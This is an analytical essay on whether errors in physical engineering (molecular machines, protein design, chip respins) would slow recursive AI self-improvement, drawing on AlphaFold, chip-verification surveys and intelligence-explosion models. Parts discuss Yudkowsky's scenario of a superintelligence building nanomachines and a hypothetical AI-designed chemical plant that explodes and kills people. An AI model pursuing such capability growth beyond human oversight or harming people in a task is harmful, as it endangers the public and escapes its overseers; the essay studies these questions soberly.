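An engineer only has to predict the molecules in the design, not every molecule. A commenter under *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* quotes Drexler as saying that scientists seek the unknown while engineers avoid it. Drexler suggests keeping the inside of a machine sealed and clean, so that its designer never has to work out what stray molecules would do. In the diamond project, this would help keep out stray hydrogen atoms, which could make a tip useless, but it wouldn't stop the tip from pulling the carbon pair back up.

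Another commenter there points out that chip designers use detailed physics only for single transistors. They then treat each transistor as a simple part with known behaviour, and design circuits with millions of them. An AI could do the same with a small set of molecular parts. But transistor designers check their calculations against real transistors, so this approach would mostly reduce the number of measurements. An AI might need to measure 50 parts thoroughly instead of testing thousands of complete machines.

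The AI could also pursue several plans at once, so that only one has to work. Suppose a machine takes four stages to build, and each design for a stage has a 20% chance of working (a made-up figure). With one design per stage, the whole plan works 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. With ten designs per stage, the chance that at least one works at every stage is

(1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁴ ≈ 63%.

This assumes that the designs fail independently and that any working version of one stage fits the next. Unless all ten versions can run in the same beaker without interfering, someone also has to run an experiment to find out which one worked, so that the AI can use it.

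*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, suggests building one device that works whichever guess is right. Its example is GPS, whose engineers allowed for running the satellites' clocks with or without Einstein's correction for relativity, so they didn't have to settle before launch whether it was needed. The page also suggests getting more from each test. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one by one.

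### What AlphaFold made unnecessary

Yudkowsky answered the LessWrong post with the example of protein folding. He said that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for proteins chosen to be predictable, but AlphaFold, a far weaker AI, later predicted the shapes of natural ones. He thinks the post's reasoning would have led its author to call AlphaFold impossible.

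A protein chain has too many possible shapes to try one by one. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying a trillion every second would take about 10²⁸ years, yet many real proteins fold within milliseconds. AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without trying all the possibilities or simulating the folding. In a blind test in 2020, it typically placed the atoms of a protein's backbone within about 0.1 nanometres of their measured positions.

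*Protein folds vs. protein folding*, an opinion article in a scientific journal, says programs that predict protein structures take seconds per structure and have now predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can therefore often learn a protein's shape without months of X-ray crystallography. Outeiral (2026) calls one of these programs, AlphaFold 2, the most significant advance in computational biology this century.

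This is strong evidence against the argument that an AI can't predict what a molecule will do because it can't calculate all the forces. In 2012 the biophysicist had used protein folding as an example of how badly such calculations went. But AlphaFold learned from an archive of well over 100,000 measured structures, and no comparable archive exists for diamond gears. So AlphaFold supports the protein stage of Yudkowsky's plan much better than the later stage, which uses other materials.

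Even for proteins, a designer needs to know more than the shape. Sokolsky complained in 2022 that AlphaFold predicted a single stable shape for each protein and could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that bind to them. Later versions can predict these groups and bound molecules, but a machine's parts also have to change shape at the right time. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, first published in Quanta, concludes that AlphaFold 2 has made the need for experiments clearer and has not replaced them.

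Recent studies have found other gaps. IBBR's *Why AI Can't Yet Crack the Code of RNA and DNA Folding* (2025) reports that AI still sometimes fails to reproduce the measured structures of RNA and DNA. *AI Growing Pains Reach Scientific Labs, New RPI Study Finds* (Versel, 2026) describes a blind spot in protein prediction. Makhatadze, the scientist behind the RPI study, recommends checking AI predictions with simulations of how the atoms move. These simulations are calculations, so gaining some of the missing accuracy may not require a laboratory.

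### How often designed proteins work

Protein designers work on the reverse of the prediction problem: they choose a shape or function, then look for amino acids that produce it. In 2003, five years before Yudkowsky wrote out his plan, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a small protein called Top7 with a shape not seen in nature. X-ray measurements showed that the protein matched the design to within about 0.12 nanometres. So Yudkowsky's claim about specially chosen proteins was already true in at least one case, without a superintelligence.

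The most common test of design software today is designing a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. With older methods, often fewer than one design in 100 worked. A 2025 paper on the program BindCraft reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. The same year, the company Chai Discovery tested its Chai-2 model on a harder problem, designing antibodies from scratch, and about 16% of the designs bound to their targets.

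Chai-2's results are also a good test of the idea that only one of several plans has to work. The company tried up to 20 designs on each of 52 targets. If each design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs would produce at least one success for about 97% of targets. The company found a working antibody for only half. The failures were concentrated on certain targets, where trying more designs of the same sort probably helps much less than this calculation suggests.

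The parts of a molecular machine have to move or drive reactions, while a binder only has to stick to its target. gizn's *Protein Hallucination* cites a *Nature* list of problems that still challenged protein designers in 2024, including new catalysts and proteins that change shape. Designers have since made progress on catalysts. In 2025, researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute designed efficient enzymes for a standard test reaction without the usual screening of huge numbers of mutants. But they still had to make and test the enzymes to find out which ones worked well.

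Design software also has trouble recognising impossible requests. The same post quotes the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi as saying that the software "never, ever says, 'no, this is not doable'".

At these success rates, today's software is very unlikely to design a complicated protein machine that works the first time. The rates are much less of an obstacle for an AI that can run a few tests. If a machine needs ten new parts, a laboratory could make 20 versions of each and measure all 200 in one batch. The AI could then use the best version of each part or, if every version of a part failed, study why.

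### No experiments or few experiments

The two sides disagree less than the argument over one-shot designs suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that an AI would need to do some physical tests, but they don't expect these to take very long. *If Anyone Builds It* says that a design as novel as Freitas's artificial blood cell is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* accepts that an AI could learn from much less data than people need and might eventually build the machines, but expects that people could delay this by years if they wanted to.

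The main disagreement is therefore about time. In a discussion under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a commenter suggested that a million superintelligences with willing human helpers would have roughly a 50% chance of producing some very powerful nanofactory within a few years. titotal was more than 95% sure that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, but expected experiments to be the bottleneck. The commenter thought the AIs could build a specialised automated laboratory in a year or two, while titotal expected it to take more than a few years. Neither had much evidence for these figures, and the commenter called the 50% a wild guess.

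*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that writers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost never about how hard a particular technology would be to develop. To improve on guesswork, it proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state what they assume about the AI, and then estimate the time and resources it would need.

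Suppose a protein machine took 30 rounds of testing, one after another. Testing would last about 14 months if each round took two weeks, or two months if an automated laboratory finished each round in two days. Both round times are realistic for many proteins, but the number of rounds is invented. For a diamond machine, researchers would first have to find a reliable way to check whether they had put two atoms in the right place.

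## Whether physical errors would slow recursive self-improvement

A protein machine that takes 30 rounds of testing would slow AI progress only if that progress depended on the machine. AI companies improve their models mostly by running experiments on computers they already have. A physical error can slow them if it delays the next chips, data centres or power stations. How much such a delay matters depends on how far AI can improve with existing infrastructure.

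### What the software loop needs

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that the software loop could accelerate by itself. The team includes academics and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, in March 2026 AI did about 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving it only broad oversight, and by August that share had reached 26%.

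If AI could do all of this work at an expert's level, a rough estimate is that OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The company has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the estimate treats that many tokens as roughly one person's working day. Chan and colleagues allow that the result could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

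More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from economics, in which A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

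Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.3, times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After 17 months, AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

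These estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The data also come from a period when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some gains that researchers attribute to software may have come from hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs but much less in small ones. If some of the gains did come from hardware, r would be lower for an AI limited to existing computers.

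Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion can't happen. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow this much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and an AI might get better at this.

Long training runs could be a harder obstacle to overcome. The largest can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, or six to seven times in three months. Each training run would then have to deliver roughly a hundredfold improvement, unless companies made most of their gains without long runs. They can already improve a finished model with further training, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it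 is unclear how far either approach can go.

So the software loop might stall for several reasons, but costly errors in physical engineering are not among the main ones.

### Learning about the world from inside a data centre

Benthall (2015) argues on philosophical grounds in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that an AI changing its own code would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and models an AI that uses Bayes' rule. Such an AI can improve by calculating more accurately or more quickly, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its accuracy can't go beyond a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without learning from data, and it has to interact with the world to get new data.

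A ceiling slows the AI only when the AI gets close to it, and Benthall doesn't estimate how close today's AI is. According to Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold each year for a decade, so the field doesn't appear to be near its limit. An AI doing AI research can also gather its own data by training small models and seeing which do best. Benthall's point about data applies much better to turbine blades, because the AI can't observe them by running more programs.

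Benthall also shows how self-improvement could continue without exploding. Suppose each gain in intelligence, I, makes the AI better at improving itself but also makes the next gain harder to find:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I grows, the rate approaches a/c, so intelligence rises at a constant speed instead of accelerating. This could happen, but the equation doesn't show whether improvement gets harder that quickly. The estimates of r, which try to measure this, are weak evidence that it doesn't.

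In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly make it good at everything else. Reed argues that nobody gets good at a task without practising it, and that most tasks are recorded only as descriptions and advice. Programmers have put huge amounts of finished code online, but there is no similar record of people negotiating a deal or running a company. Reed compares training on such descriptions to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

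Better learning methods can't extract skills from records that don't exist. Simulated practice may not help either, because scoring an attempt requires knowing what success looks like. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Scores could be even more misleading for tasks that AI companies understand less well than coding. Reed adds that some of the information needed for business doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy. Reed therefore expects AI to become generally superhuman only through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

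This argument is weaker for engineering than for business. Whether a bracket holds its load doesn't depend on customers' opinions, and an automated laboratory can produce thousands of such results without waiting for a market. But the argument does apply to foundries, where text about casting is plentiful but complete records of the work are rare. It is also a reason to distrust a simulator that nobody has checked against real parts.

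Even if Reed is right, the software loop could keep going for a while, because AI research supplies both the problems and a way to score the answers. This might produce an AI that is far better than people at AI research but still a mediocre engineer. It would start making costly errors when it turned to chips and factories, after software had improved a great deal. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish coding, where AI can test its own attempts quickly, from fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slower, noisier or more expensive.

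### A chip that takes 24 months

Physical engineering affects AI most directly through chips. Suppose a new AI chip takes 18 months to design and six months to build and test. The design time is realistic for a large chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, a director at the engineering software company Ansys says that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate that manufacturing alone takes three to four months, during which the silicon wafers pass through thousands of steps.

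If AI makes design 100 times faster, those 18 months shrink to about five and a half days. The whole cycle falls from 24 months to about 6.2, so it is only about four times as fast. Now suppose that a build fails and the firm has to manufacture the chip again, with a quick fix to the design. Each failure adds another six months:

| Failed builds | Human design | AI design | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
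| 0 | 24 months | 6.2 months | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 30 months | 12.2 months | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 36 months | 18.2 months | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 42 months | 24.2 months | 1.7 times |

One failure on a chip lengthens a human team's development cycle by a quarter, but it would nearly double the AI's shorter cycle. Physical errors therefore become the main cause of delay as AI gets faster at everything else. Even so, the AI would have to fail three times on one chip before it took as long as a human team that made no errors.

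The AI can also spend some of the time it saves on checking. In this example, a failed build adds six months, so an extra month of checking saves time on average if it lowers the chance of failure by more than about 17 percentage points. An AI that works 100 times as fast as the old team could do more than eight years' worth of the team's checking in that month. If the first build fails 60% of the time and the second always works, the cycle takes 9.8 months on average. If the AI spends another 1.6 months on checks and cuts the risk of failure to 20%, the average falls to nine months.

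A firm can start one chip before it finishes the last. If the AI began a new design every month, a new chip could arrive every month, even though each took six months to make. But designs begun before the first chip was tested couldn't use anything the firm learned from the test. If they all relied on the same wrong assumption about how the chip would heat up, the firm might have six faulty designs in production before it found out.

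### How often new chips work the first time

*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips had a design that was ready for production the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, runs the survey regularly with the Wilson Research Group.

Earlier figures were higher, at 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, but they aren't directly comparable with the later ones. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey began recruiting people differently in 2024. That change doesn't affect the drop from 14.4% to 5%, but the sample was small. The study's summary, *2026 Functional Verification Study: Executive Findings* (2026), reports 320 participants working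 on such chips. If all of them answered the question, 5% is 16 people.

Most of the failures are more like a prototype breaking on a test stand than a costly error. Wong and colleagues say the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, so firms expect to revise it. Engineers can still use an imperfect first version to find faults and test software.

Redesigns are expensive. The firm needs new masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print each layer of the chip, and a full set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. A redesign also delays the chip, and Wong and colleagues estimate that being three months late with an AI chip can cost billions of dollars. A firm might therefore sensibly pay for masks for several versions at once, in the hope that one would work.

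Intel has had particular trouble with chip revisions. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) reports that Intel's Ice Lake chip went through six revisions. Intel first switched on its successor, Sapphire Rapids, in June 2020 and was still revising it in mid-2022. *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) reports that Tan has since demanded that the first version of a chip go straight into production. Designers are allowed a second version but lose their jobs if they need a third. Nenni mentions the risk that engineers will stop trying anything bold, which would also slow progress.

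A design flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell chip affected the AI industry directly. Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip was "100% Nvidia's fault"* describes an August 2024 report that the flaw might delay deliveries, including to Google and Microsoft, by about three months. Nvidia changed a mask so that more of the chips it made would be usable, but didn't have to change what the chip did. The customers still had their older chips, so the flaw only postponed an increase in their computing power.

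### What kind of facts the chip designers lacked

Mistakes in a chip's logic are still a major cause of redesigns. Finding them takes little new knowledge of the physical world, since the evidence is already in the design files, but a chip has too many possible states to check one by one. A circuit with only 100 one-bit memory cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible states, and a modern AI chip has billions of transistors.

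Engineers deal with this by running millions of random tests in software. They also use formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that part of the design behaves correctly for every possible input. A better reasoner could find more of these faults without new measurements, so AI should eventually help a great deal.

Other faults are harder to find in advance. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips whose parts each pass their checks but fail together when hardware, software and power use interact under real conditions. Different teams may have tested the parts separately, or nobody may have written down what the designers of one part assumed about another. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says that established chipmakers have learned over decades which rare conditions ruin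 projects, while carmakers and cloud companies designing their first chips have not. An AI might get this sort of tacit knowledge from an established chipmaker's records, if the company let it read them.

AI is already common in functional verification, but mostly for separate tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants reported using AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% said they had integrated it broadly into their verification process. Participants mainly use it to find the causes of faults, write tests and find what the tests have missed. They report higher productivity and faster debugging, but have trouble connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results.

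First-time success fell while AI use was this widespread, but AI may still have helped. The survey couldn't establish the cause of the fall, and designers are attempting harder chips. Wong and colleagues say chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. If both figures hold, each year's chips take about 25% more work than the last. Like the bridge builders before Tacoma Narrows, chip designers use better methods to attempt harder projects. A faster AI designer might do the same, and its failure rate could stay high even as its chips improved.

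### Generation time

Failed builds matter more when each generation of AI has to wait for the one before. In some mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, an AI's capability becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough.

If a generation never takes less than six months, an AI can go through at most ten generations in five years. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so the total after ten is also finite, even if each improvement is much larger than the last.

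Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose an AI's capability is 2 on some scale, and each generation adds the square of the current value. If each generation takes six months, capability rises from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two years. If the AI instead improved continuously at the same rate, its capability would become infinite after three months.

Ray Solomonoff, the inventor of Solomonoff induction, described a case in 1985 in which generation time does shrink to zero. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

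2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years.

An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, but only if the researchers never had to wait for anything except their own thinking. If making a new chip takes at least three months, the doubling time stops shrinking after the fourth doubling. Computers would then become 16 times as fast each year, which is astonishingly fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

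The time per generation must also shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, so an infinite number of generations would never finish. The first 1,000 would take about seven and a half years.

Hardly anyone expects infinite intelligence, so the theorem doesn't refute many actual forecasts. It is more useful for showing how much depends on the minimum time needed to finish a generation. As an invented example, suppose each new generation of chips doubles the capability of AI. With one generation every six months, capability grows 1,024-fold in five years. If one failed build per generation stretches each generation to a year, it grows only 32-fold. A failure that doubles the length of just one cycle can therefore make a large difference if it keeps happening.

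Some parts of AI development take much longer to improve than others. Ord estimates that an AI could redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that improving the model's main training takes months. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The slower parts still limit overall progress, because repeatedly improving one small part soon stops helping if everything else stays the same.

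Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Progress would first speed up as AI replaced slow human work, then continue at a fast exponential rate once generation times stopped shrinking, and finally level off as AI approached some limit, perhaps of its chips, algorithms or training data. Physical errors would matter most in the middle phase if progress then depended on new hardware, and they might slow progress without preventing it. If software improvements alone took AI to the limit of its existing chips, physical errors would matter mainly afterwards.

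### How much AI progress depends on new hardware

Genewein and colleagues make two claims about physical limits. The simpler one is that AI can't speed up manufacturing without limit, so the need for better chips will slow self-improvement. In the table of chip cycles, building and testing still take six months no matter how fast the design work becomes.

Genewein and colleagues' other claim applies only if an abstraction barrier keeps AI from forming concepts people don't already have. To get past it, AI might have to check new concepts against the physical world. The speed of chemical reactions and moving machinery would then limit how fast the hardware loop runs, and perhaps how fast intelligence grows. This limit seems less relevant to the next few generations of chips, which engineers can probably design with existing concepts. Genewein and colleagues think that even behind such a barrier,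 large groups of AIs might together become much more capable than people.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how much a hardware delay would slow AI progress. They estimate that each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms make the same chips about three times as useful. Multiplied together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year.

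Suppose failed designs stopped chips from improving for three years, while spending kept growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rates. Effective computing power would grow about 420-fold in that time instead of 1,400-fold, and would reach the 1,400-fold level about seven months later than it otherwise would have. Even in this extreme case, the delay would be modest.

Halting construction of new data centres would slow self-improvement much more. With no new hardware, the same growth in algorithms would give a 27-fold increase in three years. But most of this construction uses kinds of chips and buildings that engineers have made many times before. An AI running such a project could copy what already works, as Intel does with its factories, and would be missing fewer facts than if it designed a new kind of chip.

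These calculations treat the three factors as independent, which they may not be. If researchers need more computing power to find better algorithms, a delay in hardware would slow software too. But if software progress became ten times as fast, new hardware would contribute little by comparison. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which AI speeds up research on both software and hardware. This can in principle cause an explosion if automation is fast enough, even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

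An accident could slow AI progress even if it had nothing to do with chips. If an AI designed a chemical plant that exploded and killed people living nearby, governments might respond by restricting the training of more capable models. Genewein and colleagues think that large, visible accidents could make further increases in scale politically or commercially impossible, though competition between countries might override the pressure to slow down.

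### What the forecasts assume about hardware

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the shortest timelines for advanced AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

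Errors in new chip designs could hardly affect a forecast this short. On the 24-month schedule, a chip whose design began in December 2026 would not reach production until December 2028. A software loop weaker than the group expects, or delays to hardware already on its way, would be more likely to make the forecast wrong.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That leaves time for seven consecutive 24-month chip cycles, so failed builds and slow factories could make a large difference. Engineers, or their AIs, would also have time to learn from early failures.

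Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Like Reed, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Physical errors fit this view, since a firm that has watched an AI wreck an engine will probably let it do less of the next design. But the view doesn't depend on such errors, because a firm might take years to change its approval process even for an AI that never made a mistake.

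Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it has automated AI research. It is less sure that enough very capable AIs could then build any advanced technology within a few years. It complains that almost nobody estimates how hard particular technologies are to develop, and this is true of chip factories as well as nanotechnology. It suggests starting such estimates with AIs that only match top human experts. If a billion of those could build the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too, so a forecaster wouldn't need to know exactly what a superintelligence would be like.

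Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the kind of estimate it wants. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and estimated that its output could double in weeks. If that is right, electricity might slow the hardware loop much less than chips do.

Calculations like this are better at showing that something is possible than at predicting how long it will take. Epoch AI's best historical example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. He was right, but nobody could have used his equation to predict how many test firings the F-1 engine would need.
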